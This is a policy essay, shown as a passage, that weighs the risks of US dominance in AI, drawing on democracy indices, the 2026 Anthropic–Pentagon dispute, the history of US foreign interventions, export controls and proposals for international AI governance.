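*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, is the harshest of the major recent assessments of US democracy. It scores countries from 0 to 1 on an index that combines the quality of elections with civil liberties and checks on the executive. The US score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. In 2025 alone, the score dropped 24% and the country fell from 20th to 51st of 179. V-Dem no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy, for the first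 time in over 50 years. China is in the lowest group, along with North Korea and Belarus.

V-Dem's score for how well Congress constrains the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year, while its score for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. These scores matter more here than the overall index because the president would command a dominant country's military AI. Some of the fall may be temporary. Congress tends to constrain a president less when the president's party holds the majority, and one election can change that. V-Dem rescores elections only in years when a country holds them, so its 2025 election score still reflects the 2024 vote, which it considers free and fair. The next edition will cover the November 2026 midterms.

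Freedom House, an American nonprofit, reports a much smaller decline. Its *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) gives the United States 81 points out of 100, three fewer than a year earlier, and still rates it "Free". China gets 9. The American score has fallen 12 points in 20 years, under presidents of both parties, and is now the lowest since the scale began in 2002. Much of that decline came before Trump's second term.

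V-Dem and Freedom House both rely on judgement, but they gather it differently. V-Dem asks scholars detailed questions about each country and combines their answers with a statistical model that adjusts for some scholars being stricter than others. At Freedom House, outside analysts propose scores, advisers vet them, and the staff and experts agree on a consensus, as Global Democracy Coalition's *Freedom in the World Report 2026* (2026) explains. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at countable outcomes, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign of the worldwide decline that expert ratings show. They suggested that the experts may have become gloomier. V-Dem's model can correct for one harsh scholar but can't easily detect when all of them become harsher at once.

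That criticism concerns world averages from before 2025, so it doesn't refute the American figures, but it is a good reason not to rely on the exact size of the fall. Critics have also said that Freedom House favours American allies. Nils Steiner tested for this bias in 2016 and found clear evidence of it during the Cold War and weaker evidence since. Such a bias would make a falling American score more credible.

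Both ratings put the United States far above China, and both show the US score falling. They don't give a value for *g*, because they mostly measure how governments treat their own people, and no formula converts 81 points into the probability that a government would behave well with unprecedented power. But they show how quickly the condition can change. Amodei's first essay on an alliance of democracies is from 2024. The following year, the V-Dem score of the United States, which would lead the alliance, fell by about a quarter.

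### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought over who decides what the military may do with AI. Defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) wanted a contract allowing "all lawful uses".

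*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a February 24 meeting at which the secretary, Pete Hegseth, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. Hegseth then gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and keep the department's partners from working with it. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, to get Claude without the restrictions.

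Anthropic refused. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the military, not a company, makes military decisions, but argued that current models are too unreliable to operate weapons on their own and that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democracy. He pointed out that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine these records into a picture of anyone's life.

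DW quotes the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that it had no interest in either of the forbidden uses: mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", and weapons that operate without human involvement. Parnell and Amodei may both have been right, because they seem to have meant different things by surveillance. If buying and combining commercial data is legal, a promise to avoid illegal surveillance doesn't cover it.

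In the dispute over the clause, the undersecretary Emil Michael accused Amodei of wanting to control the military personally and of having a "God complex", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Thayer (2026) makes a more serious version of this objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, granting that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but arguing that armed forces can't plan properly if a supplier they depend on reserves control over lawful uses. In a democracy, elected officials are supposed to decide how the army fights, and nobody elected Amodei.

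On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The government then issued formal designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

Anthropic won the first case on August 27, when Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. Lin noted that Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential days before calling it a threat, and that his department had continued negotiating with it afterwards. Lin wrote that citing national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". The department remained free to choose another supplier.

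On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the risk that an over-restricted model would shut down during an operation. The majority also found that the department had acted over a contract term, not Anthropic's opinions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was meant for sabotage and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

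On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

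It is ordinary to drop a supplier over its terms, but not to try to cut an American company off from every military contractor because it wouldn't change them. A court stopped that attempt within six months, which counts in favour of American institutions, but neither ruling settled whether the military may use AI for the two purposes in dispute. Anthropic's limits existed only in its own terms of use, so they stop applying when the military stops using Claude. In September the department expected to have moved all its classified AI work elsewhere by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Hegseth had told the company that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. Having several suppliers protects a country against a secret loyalty in one supplier's models, but it also makes it easy for the government to get round a single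 supplier's refusal.

### Restraint abroad

A country can respect its own citizens' rights and still bully other countries. But the most encouraging precedent is the period from 1945 to 1949, when the United States alone had atomic bombs and did not use them to conquer or disarm the Soviet Union. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a famous campaigner against nuclear weapons, was among those who suggested that the West should be ready to threaten war to make Moscow accept international control. When the Soviets blockaded West Berlin in 1948, President Truman supplied the city by air for almost a year. Stalin might not have been as restrained with the same monopoly.

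But Truman's nuclear monopoly gave him less power than the word "monopoly" suggests. The United States had about nine bombs in the middle of 1946 and about 50 two years later, which might not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. The Baruch Plan for international control is also limited evidence of restraint. In July 1946, a few weeks after presenting it, the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific. The Soviets proposed instead that the Americans destroy their bombs first and agree on inspections later. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Drexel notes that many of the people who built the bomb expected a lasting advantage, but it was gone in four years. The episode shows how a democracy behaved with a small, short-lived advantage over a very strong opponent.

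The record against weaker countries is worse. In 1953 the CIA and British intelligence helped overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, who had nationalised a British oil company with the support of Iran's parliament. The shah then ruled more and more autocratically until the revolution of 1979. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counts 64 secret American attempts to change foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. American voters didn't know about most of these attempts, so they couldn't object to them.

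The checks that defenders of American dominance rely on were all in place before the Iraq war, but they failed to catch the error in the main justification for it. Secrecy doesn't explain this failure, because Congress debated the war in public in 2002 and authorised it, with 77 of 100 senators in favour. American forces invaded the next year without the approval of the UN Security Council. The main justification was that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones, but it had no such stockpiles. Well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died violently in the war and the fighting that followed.

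Democracy did help correct mistakes later. A Senate investigation in 1975 exposed many covert operations, and Congress then set up permanent committees to oversee the intelligence agencies. In 2006 voters took control of Congress from President George W. Bush's party, largely because of the Iraq War. Bush sent more troops anyway, and the last ones didn't leave until 2011, too late to help many Iraqis. Still, a dominant autocracy might never correct itself, so this counts in America's favour.

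American democracy seems to have restrained the government most when war would have killed many Americans, and least when the target was weak and either the operation was secret or the public was misinformed. Dominance in AI would make every other country weak by comparison. The means of coercion would include hacking and unmanned weapons, which are easier to hide than an invasion and put few American lives at risk. The 1953 coup in Iran is therefore probably a better guide than the 1948 Berlin blockade to how much democracy would restrain a US government dominant in AI.

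Some supporters also expect American AI to spread American freedoms automatically. Drexel, who wants the United States to lead, doubts this. American engineers designed the internet to be open and hard to control, but China, with help from American companies, turned it into a powerful tool for surveillance and censorship. If American leadership is valuable partly because it would spread American values, Washington would have to promote those values separately from its efforts to lead in AI.

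### Promises made before dominance

In September 1944 President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed at Hyde Park that their countries would keep working together on atomic energy after the war. British scientists were already helping to build the bomb. Roosevelt died the following April. In August 1946 Congress, most of whose members had never heard of the agreement, passed the Atomic Energy Act, which ended nearly all of the cooperation. Britain had to develop its own bomb, which took until 1952.

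That promise could fail without anyone acting in bad faith. Roosevelt presumably meant it, but the people who later held power had not made it and no longer needed British help. Fearon described this commitment problem between enemies, and the example shows that it also arises between close allies. An American president could sincerely promise in 2027 never to use AI to dictate terms to friendly countries, but by 2035 a successor might consider that promise a predecessor's mistake.

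An entrenched advantage may last through many changes of government. Freedom House's ratings give a rough idea of how likely a country is to stay free over that time. Of 87 countries rated Free in 2005, 76 stayed Free for the next 20 years, so 13% lost that status. If countries kept losing it at the same rate, about half would do so within a century. The United States is richer than most of those countries and its democracy is older, which should improve its chances. But "Free" is a low bar for a country with power over everyone else, and none of the 87 had to resist the temptation to abuse that much power. A *g* of 0.8 might be reasonable for the first ten years but much too high for the first hundred.

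Democracies also benefit from turnover, since a bad president leaves after four or eight years and the next may be better. This is probably the best reason to prefer a dominant democracy, but it holds only while elections can still remove whoever controls the AI. If even one government used its advantage to end real competition for office, voters couldn't reverse that at the next election.

Some rulers have successfully limited their own power. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast studied England after the revolution of 1688, which made the crown depend on Parliament for money. Lenders had been wary of kings who could refuse to repay them. Once Parliament could hold the king to his debts, government borrowing rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years, which made the crown more powerful. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) makes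 a similar case about the United States after 1945. Weaker countries accepted American leadership partly because alliances such as NATO gave them a voice, and because they could watch American politics and lobby in Washington.

Ikenberry's model is the most attractive one for American leadership in AI, but it depends on others having some power to retaliate if the leader breaks its promises, and dominance might remove that power. Parliament could bind the king because it controlled taxes and had just replaced his predecessor. Western Europe had influence in Washington because the United States needed its help against the Soviet Union.

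### What could bind a leader in advance

A law can bind presidents who never agreed with it. The Atomic Energy Act, which ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, also transferred control of the bomb from the army to a civilian commission when no other country had the bomb. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes comparable laws for AI. One would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States. Another would stop the government from buying bulk data on Americans for surveillance, which would have settled half of Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War. A third would give anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them.

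Congress can repeal a statute as easily as it passed it, and presidents can interpret one so narrowly that it barely limits them. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires presidents to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves them. In 2011 the Obama administration kept bombing Libya past the deadline, arguing that the campaign didn't amount to "hostilities". Control of funding has worked better. In 1973 Congress cut off funds for bombing Cambodia, and the bombing stopped on the date Congress had set. But a cyber operation that reuses existing models and computers may need hardly any new money, and the check works only if Congress is willing to use it. That willingness has declined the most, by V-Dem's measure.

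Courts can protect people the majority dislikes, but they are slow and defer to the executive in wartime. In April 2026 the appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military suppliers during an active conflict. By the time it ruled in September, the department had nearly finished replacing Claude. Winning in one court may also not be enough. After Lin's ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. He had a point, because the second designation still stood.

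AI could strengthen courts in one respect. Amodei suggests that a court or legal review panel might hold an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, or that developers might train the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight. Judges now depend on officials to carry out their orders, but a working switch would let a judge disable the weapons directly. The executive would still buy, install and update the software, however, so someone independent would have to check that the switch remained connected. The switch would also be a target for enemies.

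Outside inspection can reveal that a leader has broken its word, which matters because a leader faces no consequences for a breach that stays secret. But inspection can't force anyone to stop. Powerful states also tend to exempt whatever matters most to them. The United States lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its civilian nuclear sites, but not those of direct significance to national security. New START, a nuclear treaty with Russia, went further and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year of the other's forces. Each government let inspectors in because it wanted to see the other's missiles. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. A country so far ahead in AI that it would learn little from inspecting others would have much less reason to open its own data centres.

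A treaty creates duties to other governments, which a domestic law usually doesn't. It also gives the leading country's officials a legal reason to object when someone proposes to break it. But most arms control treaties allow withdrawal. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty after giving the required six months' notice. Treaties are also hard to enforce against a great power. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States had already withdrawn from the proceedings, and it then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. A country dominant in AI would have much more power over the world than the United States had in 1986.

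Amodei's coalition of democracies would combine several of these methods, since its members would have to adopt safeguards against AI-powered repression to belong. That requirement would be valuable if it applied to every member. But the essay doesn't explain who would expel the United States for failing to meet it, when American chips and models are much of the reason to join.

The other members have some leverage through the chip supply chain. If the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea agreed to withhold what they supply, they could slow American AI, so Washington would have a selfish reason to keep its promises. They would lose that leverage if the United States learned to make those supplies itself, perhaps with the help of the AI they had helped build. As long as they keep it, they don't have to accept American terms on every important matter, so the United States has a lead but not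 dominance.

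## What other countries can object to

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea can bargain with Washington because American AI depends on what they make. Most countries have nothing comparable to withhold. Almost four out of five people live outside the United States and China, and American dominance would affect them too. Even if America treated them well, they could still object that they have no vote in Washington and no part in its deals with Beijing.

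### Unfree under a kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as being subject to someone's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not they use it. A slave whose kind master hasn't beaten him or given him an order in years is still a slave, because the master could give an order tomorrow. Pettit's *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010) extends the idea to states. A country at the mercy of a benevolent power is unfree, because that power could stop being benevolent at any time.

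Agreeing to depend on someone doesn't remove the problem. Pettit elsewhere imagines a drinker who gives a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and tells the friend to return it only at 24 hours' notice. The friend interferes with the drinker but doesn't dominate them, because the drinker set the terms and can change them. A government that rents computing from an American company has also agreed to the arrangement, but it has no say over when the US government may order the company to stop providing it.

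Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, philosophers who defend a more traditional idea of freedom, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If the master will almost certainly never give an order, they see little loss of freedom. Even by their standard, though, a small risk adds up when a country depends on a supplier for a long time. A 2% yearly chance of being cut off becomes a 33% chance over 20 years. Governments also adapt to such risks in advance. A finance minister who worries about losing access to American models may quietly drop a tax on American technology companies, leaving no record of a threat.

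Applied strictly, Pettit's idea would make nearly every relationship between a large country and a small one objectionable. It is more useful when treated as a matter of degree, which depends on how much harm the stronger state can do, how quickly it can do it, and how much it would lose by doing so.

Pettit thinks that only states that represent their people can claim freedom from domination. Gädeke (2016) disagrees in *The Domination of States*, arguing that whoever dominates a state also dominates its people, at least in their power to decide how they are governed. Gädeke's view seems better suited to AI. If the US government cut off the cloud services that Vietnamese hospitals use, patients would suffer at least as much as the Communist Party. Accepting this view doesn't oblige anyone to sell surveillance software to the Vietnamese police, since refusing to supply a tool is different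 from controlling something that a whole population already needs.

In a later essay, *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit includes multinational corporations, as well as governments, among the bodies that can dominate a people. When Anthropic chose which partners could use Mythos Preview, it also decided which foreign banks and hospitals would have to wait for the best tool for finding flaws in their own software, and those institutions had no way to appeal.

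### What a leader can offer in return

Some theorists think the world is better off with a dominant power. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the Depression was so deep and long because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was not yet willing to. He thought some country had to keep its markets open to other countries' goods, lend when private lenders stopped, and rescue banks in a panic. Political scientists developed this into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that a single leading state can provide order that benefits everyone, because it gains enough from that order to make maintaining it worthwhile.

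A leader in AI could provide similar services by finding and repairing flaws in software that every country uses, testing models for dangerous abilities, and warning others about incidents. Poor countries couldn't afford to do much of this themselves. But the theory doesn't show that one state has to do it all. Duncan Snidal pointed out in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) that a small group of states can also supply such benefits, and that a hegemon strong enough to supply them may be strong enough to make others contribute more than the benefits are worth.

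Ikenberry argues that a wise leader binds itself with rules. Roland (2003), reviewing *After Victory*, quotes his description of stable orders as those with "low returns to power and high returns to institutions". In such an order, a country that grows stronger gains little extra ability to coerce others, so they have less reason to fear its growth. This is a good defence of American leadership but not of dominance, which by definition brings high returns to power.

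It is also unclear how firmly the rules ever bound the United States. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises much of Ikenberry's book but doubts that bodies such as NATO and the World Trade Organization really limit a hegemon's power. Ikenberry (2019), in *Reflections on After victory*, tested his argument against the Iraq War and what he calls the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. That order still constrained Washington more than no order would have, and many countries preferred it to the alternatives. But *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* warns that calling a leading state benevolent because others consent to it can hide how much it coerces them. A country may consent to American leadership partly because refusing would harm it too much.

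### Chips, cloud services and models

How quickly the US government can cut a country off depends on what the country gets from the United States. Chips the country already has would keep working, so a ban on new ones would begin to hurt only when the old ones became outdated or wore out. A cloud provider or a company that sells access to a closed model can close an account in minutes.

The United States has used this kind of power over other technologies. In March 2025, it paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine and suspended its access to commercial satellite images supplied through a US government programme, to press it towards peace talks. It restored both within about a week, after Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal. Two months later, the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft email account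 after Washington imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. Neither case involved an AI model, but many governments get AI models through the same few American companies.

In AI, the clearest evidence comes from US limits on chip exports. In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced chips almost freely, and China and other adversaries could buy practically none. Most other countries, about 120 of them, faced a default limit of roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027. That is about a quarter of the number that Elon Musk's company xAI had in a single Memphis data centre by mid-2025. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland and Portugal, were in the limited group.

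The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, partly because it insulted so many friendly countries. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which rescinded the rule in November 2026, nobody had ever enforced it. The rule therefore never left those countries short of chips. But one administration had ranked them without their agreement, and the next removed the ranking without needing their agreement either, which is very close to what Pettit means by being at someone's mercy.

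The document that rescinded the old rule also created a narrower one. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, because the bureau considers these countries more likely than most to let chips reach China. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or an adviser to the president. Any country that tolerates evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. The bureau invited comments for 60 days, but the rule took effect on the day it was published.

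Smuggling through South-East Asia is a real problem, so this rule is easier to justify than a worldwide ranking. But it exempts American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. A Malaysian company that wants to build a data centre in Johor needs a licence for its chips, while an exempt American competitor doesn't. American companies are probably easier for Washington to supervise, but the exemption means Malaysia can host plenty of computing power as long as Americans own it.

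### Selling the American stack

Washington also wants other countries to buy more American AI. A 2025 executive order set up a programme to export complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications. *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that companies submitted three times as many proposals as officials expected, and quotes the commerce official David Fogel describing "a race America has to win". The Commerce Department chose the first 33 packages in November, according to Cailian Press, a Chinese financial news service. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) describes a separate State Department programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials.

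No country has to buy these packages, and most could never build their own equivalent. But a ministry that gets its chips, cloud, models and applications from one country will find it much harder to switch suppliers than one that buys them separately. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration should treat the programme as economic statecraft and not just approve deals that companies would have made anyway. That is sensible advice for Washington, but a foreign buyer might well prefer the ordinary deals, because a government that uses exports as statecraft expects something besides money in return.

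### Whom people trust

Asked whom they trust to regulate AI, people give very different answers depending on where they live.

| Median share who trust each to regulate AI | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 countries, 2025 | 53% | 37% | 27% |
| Seven middle-income countries, 2026 | 34% | 35% | 43% |

The first row comes from Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) and the second from The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026), which reports on a later Pew survey. Pew asked this question in different countries each time, so the table doesn't show that opinions changed. Nine of the 25 countries in the first row are EU members, but trust in the EU was nearly as high in the other countries, at 48%. The places that trusted China most in 2026 were Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem,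 where opinions of the United States probably depend on many things besides AI.

Public opinion abroad has also turned against the United States. In 2026, people in most of the countries Pew surveyed had a better opinion of China than of the United States, according to *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Miner, 2026). *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Schulman, 2026) reports that fewer people now call the United States a reliable partner and that concern about its democracy is rising. But another poll, described in *Global survey finds sinking trust in US, Chinese leadership* (Ruberry, 2026), found that trust in both countries' leadership had fallen.

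None of these polls measured whether people would accept American or Chinese dominance. Trusting a government to regulate AI well is a weaker commitment than letting it dictate terms. Neither the United States nor China has the trust of half the public in the typical country in either row of the table, so neither could plausibly claim that the world has asked it to lead.

People may also misjudge who is ahead. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports a poll of more than 18,000 people in which clear majorities in 11 of 15 countries believed China had overtaken the United States in AI. Government tests show American models still some months ahead. If the American lead is meant to win allies by impressing them, it isn't working very well.

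### Buying independence

Europe has the money and the engineers to depend less on America, but it is far behind. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that three American companies had about 70% of the European cloud market and European companies had 15%. That April the European Commission announced a plan for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. In September the Dutch company ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, the leading French AI company. These projects would make Europe more independent in data centres and models, but most of the advanced chips would still have to come from American designers.

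The history of European rockets suggests that attaching conditions to access can backfire. In the early 1970s, France and Germany asked the United States to launch their Symphonie communications satellites. Washington agreed on the condition that they not use the satellites commercially, because that would have competed with the international satellite system it led. Europe built its own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979 and within a decade was launching a large share of the world's commercial satellites. Advanced chips are harder to copy than rockets, so Europe would probably take longer to build its own.

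Partial independence is easier to achieve. A French ministry that runs a Chinese open-weight model on American chips in its own data centre can keep the system running in the short term without help from the US or China, though it needs them for its next upgrade.

Other countries get much of their freedom from having two AI suppliers. Suppose American AI is worth $10 billion a year to a country and the Chinese alternative $8 billion. Washington can demand concessions worth up to $2 billion, plus the cost of switching, before the country is better off leaving. If American policy cuts the Chinese alternative's value to $3 billion, that limit rises to $7 billion plus the cost of switching. American success against China would therefore increase American power over countries that have no quarrel with either side, even if nobody in Washington wanted that.

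### Shanghai and the United Nations

China offers other countries a seat in the new World AI Cooperation Organization. China and 28 other countries signed its founding treaty in July 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. The signatories include Russia, Pakistan, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia, and the organisation is outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). China also promised 5,000 training places over five years.

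Joining such a body doesn't obviously make a country less subject to domination. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and has by far the strongest AI industry among the members that China Economic Review lists. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping as calling the organisation's creation a major move by China to answer the Global South. Whether the smaller members gain any power depends on whether they can outvote China and whether China would then comply. But membership requires little of them and gives them a second place to take their business. Brazil and Indonesia, both founding members, were on the new American licence list four months later. The stated reason for the American rule is smuggling, not membership, but officials in Brasília and Jakarta may see the listing as another reason to keep a Chinese option.

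UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the signing, has his own proposal. At a summit in Barbados on November 23, 2026, he asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) lists safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements as his suggested starting points. On November 24, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports, he told the Security Council that "power on this scale cannot go unaccountable", and he meant companies as well as governments.

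Guterres comes closest to Pettit in a July speech, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, where he describes AI as an experiment on our societies "without a plan and without consent". A UN framework could give every country the same evidence about dangerous models and a place to report incidents. But it couldn't force an American company to open its laboratories unless the United States agreed, and the United States can veto any binding Security Council resolution. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. A framework without the United States would still help countries compare the AI systems they buy, but it wouldn't include the country with the most advanced models.

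### Three ways of sharing control

Amodei's entente would share control among democracies, though the United States would have most of the chips and models and so most of the influence. It would exclude China and Russia, and might also exclude many countries that Washington wants as partners. V-Dem classes India, with more than 1.4 billion people, as an electoral autocracy, so somebody would have to decide whether it qualified.

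Amodei proposes that the coalition share AI's benefits with countries that support it, and compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that spread civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s. Under that programme the United States gave Iran a research reactor, which began operating in 1967. The United States stopped supplying the fuel after the 1979 revolution, and Iran eventually got it from Argentina. Cutting off the new regime was understandable, but the case shows how benefits that depend on political support can end. For countries outside the coalition, the arrangement would still be dominance, though by a group rather than the United States alone.

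A joint project could give other countries more control. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes learning from the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. In 1964 the United States was far ahead in this technology but chose to develop it with other countries. It began with 61% of the votes, and important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than that, so it could block anything but couldn't make important decisions alone. Under new rules that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. Important decisions needed support from members with two-thirds of the votes, or from all but three of the governors on the board, whatever their share. The United States could still usually block a decision, but not one that nearly everyone else wanted.

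An advanced AI project under Intelsat's 1964 rules would leave the United States dominant, with some obligation to listen to other members. One under the 1973 rules might not, if members could enforce their votes. This would be harder than it was with satellites, because an American president who lost a vote could seize the data centres if they were in Texas. Members could spread the data centres across several countries, or divide the cryptographic keys so that no single government could run the model. China would probably stay outside, as the Soviet Union did when it created its own satellite organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Countries too poor to invest would have few votes, though Intelsat did let non-members use its satellites.

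Guaranteed shares of the benefits would reach the most people but give them the least control. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies commit to giving away part of any enormous profits. In one illustrative version, a company would give 1% of any profits between 0.1% and 1% of the world's economic output, and 20% of those between 1% and 10%. A company whose profits reached 2% of world output, over $2 trillion a year, would owe about $240 billion, or roughly $30 for every person alive, which would matter a great deal in Malawi. But the company and its government would still make all the decisions about the technology, so American dominance would continue, and people who relied on the payments would also be vulnerable to losing them.

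Shares that countries hold themselves would protect them better than yearly payments. At the Barbados summit, participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. A Caribbean pool would be tiny compared with an American data centre and would probably run on American chips. But if the region owned the machines and ran open models on them, its hospitals could keep using AI after a dispute with the US government, at least until the chips needed replacing.

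## What US policy shows about the aim

Any government that relies on American chips has to guess what the US wants its AI lead for. US actions since 2022 are better evidence than official statements, which don't settle the question. Unlike most speeches, restrictions and concessions usually require the US to give something up.

### What each aim would predict

If the aim is security, officials should concentrate on dangerous uses of AI and accept that American companies will lose some sales. They should protect American models from theft and pay for safety research. They should also welcome limits that bind both sides, as long as inspectors can check compliance.

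Officials who want supremacy would seek an advantage in everything, including ordinary civilian industry. They would refuse even mutual limits, because these would keep the United States from extending its lead. If the aim is mainly commercial, the government will relax restrictions when a company or another government offers enough in return.

Many policies fit more than one of these aims. A ban on selling chips to China hurts both weapons laboratories and toy companies, so a government seeking either security or supremacy could adopt it. Cases where two aims conflict are the most informative, such as when safety measures would slow American companies down.

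### The controls of October 2022

In October 2022, three weeks after Sullivan called for "as large of a lead as possible", the Biden administration began requiring companies to get a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. It would normally refuse these licences. According to the legal scholars Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), officials wanted to cut off the chips behind China's military modernisation and surveillance, and also those behind its "broader economy". Restricting China's military and surveillance is a security aim on almost any definition, but restricting its broader economy is one only if China's general prosperity counts as a threat.

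The rules restrict chips based on their performance. The first version covered chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections but much the same processing power. A year later officials removed connection speed from the criteria. Nvidia then offered the H20, which had a much weaker processor but plenty of fast memory.

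*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that controls of this kind can't verify who ends up using a chip or for what. If Washington had banned sales only to the Chinese army, a university could have bought the chips and lent them to the army. The breadth of the controls is therefore weak evidence that Washington wants supremacy, since a cautious official who cared only about weapons might have written the same rule.

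The reasoning behind the controls did become more ambitious, though. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general concern in 2021 and 2022 about people misusing advanced AI became a concern about China reaching AGI first. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives a similar account and adds that, after ChatGPT, senior officials increasingly believed that AGI was close and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. For someone who believes that, security requires a general lead in AI, so the first two aims are hard to tell apart.

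Commercial motives explain the controls poorly, because the Biden administration appeared willing to let American industry bear some of the cost. Steinfeld (2025) acknowledges this in *Chips, China, and Choke Points*, while arguing that the controls defeat their own purpose.

### Selling chips to China

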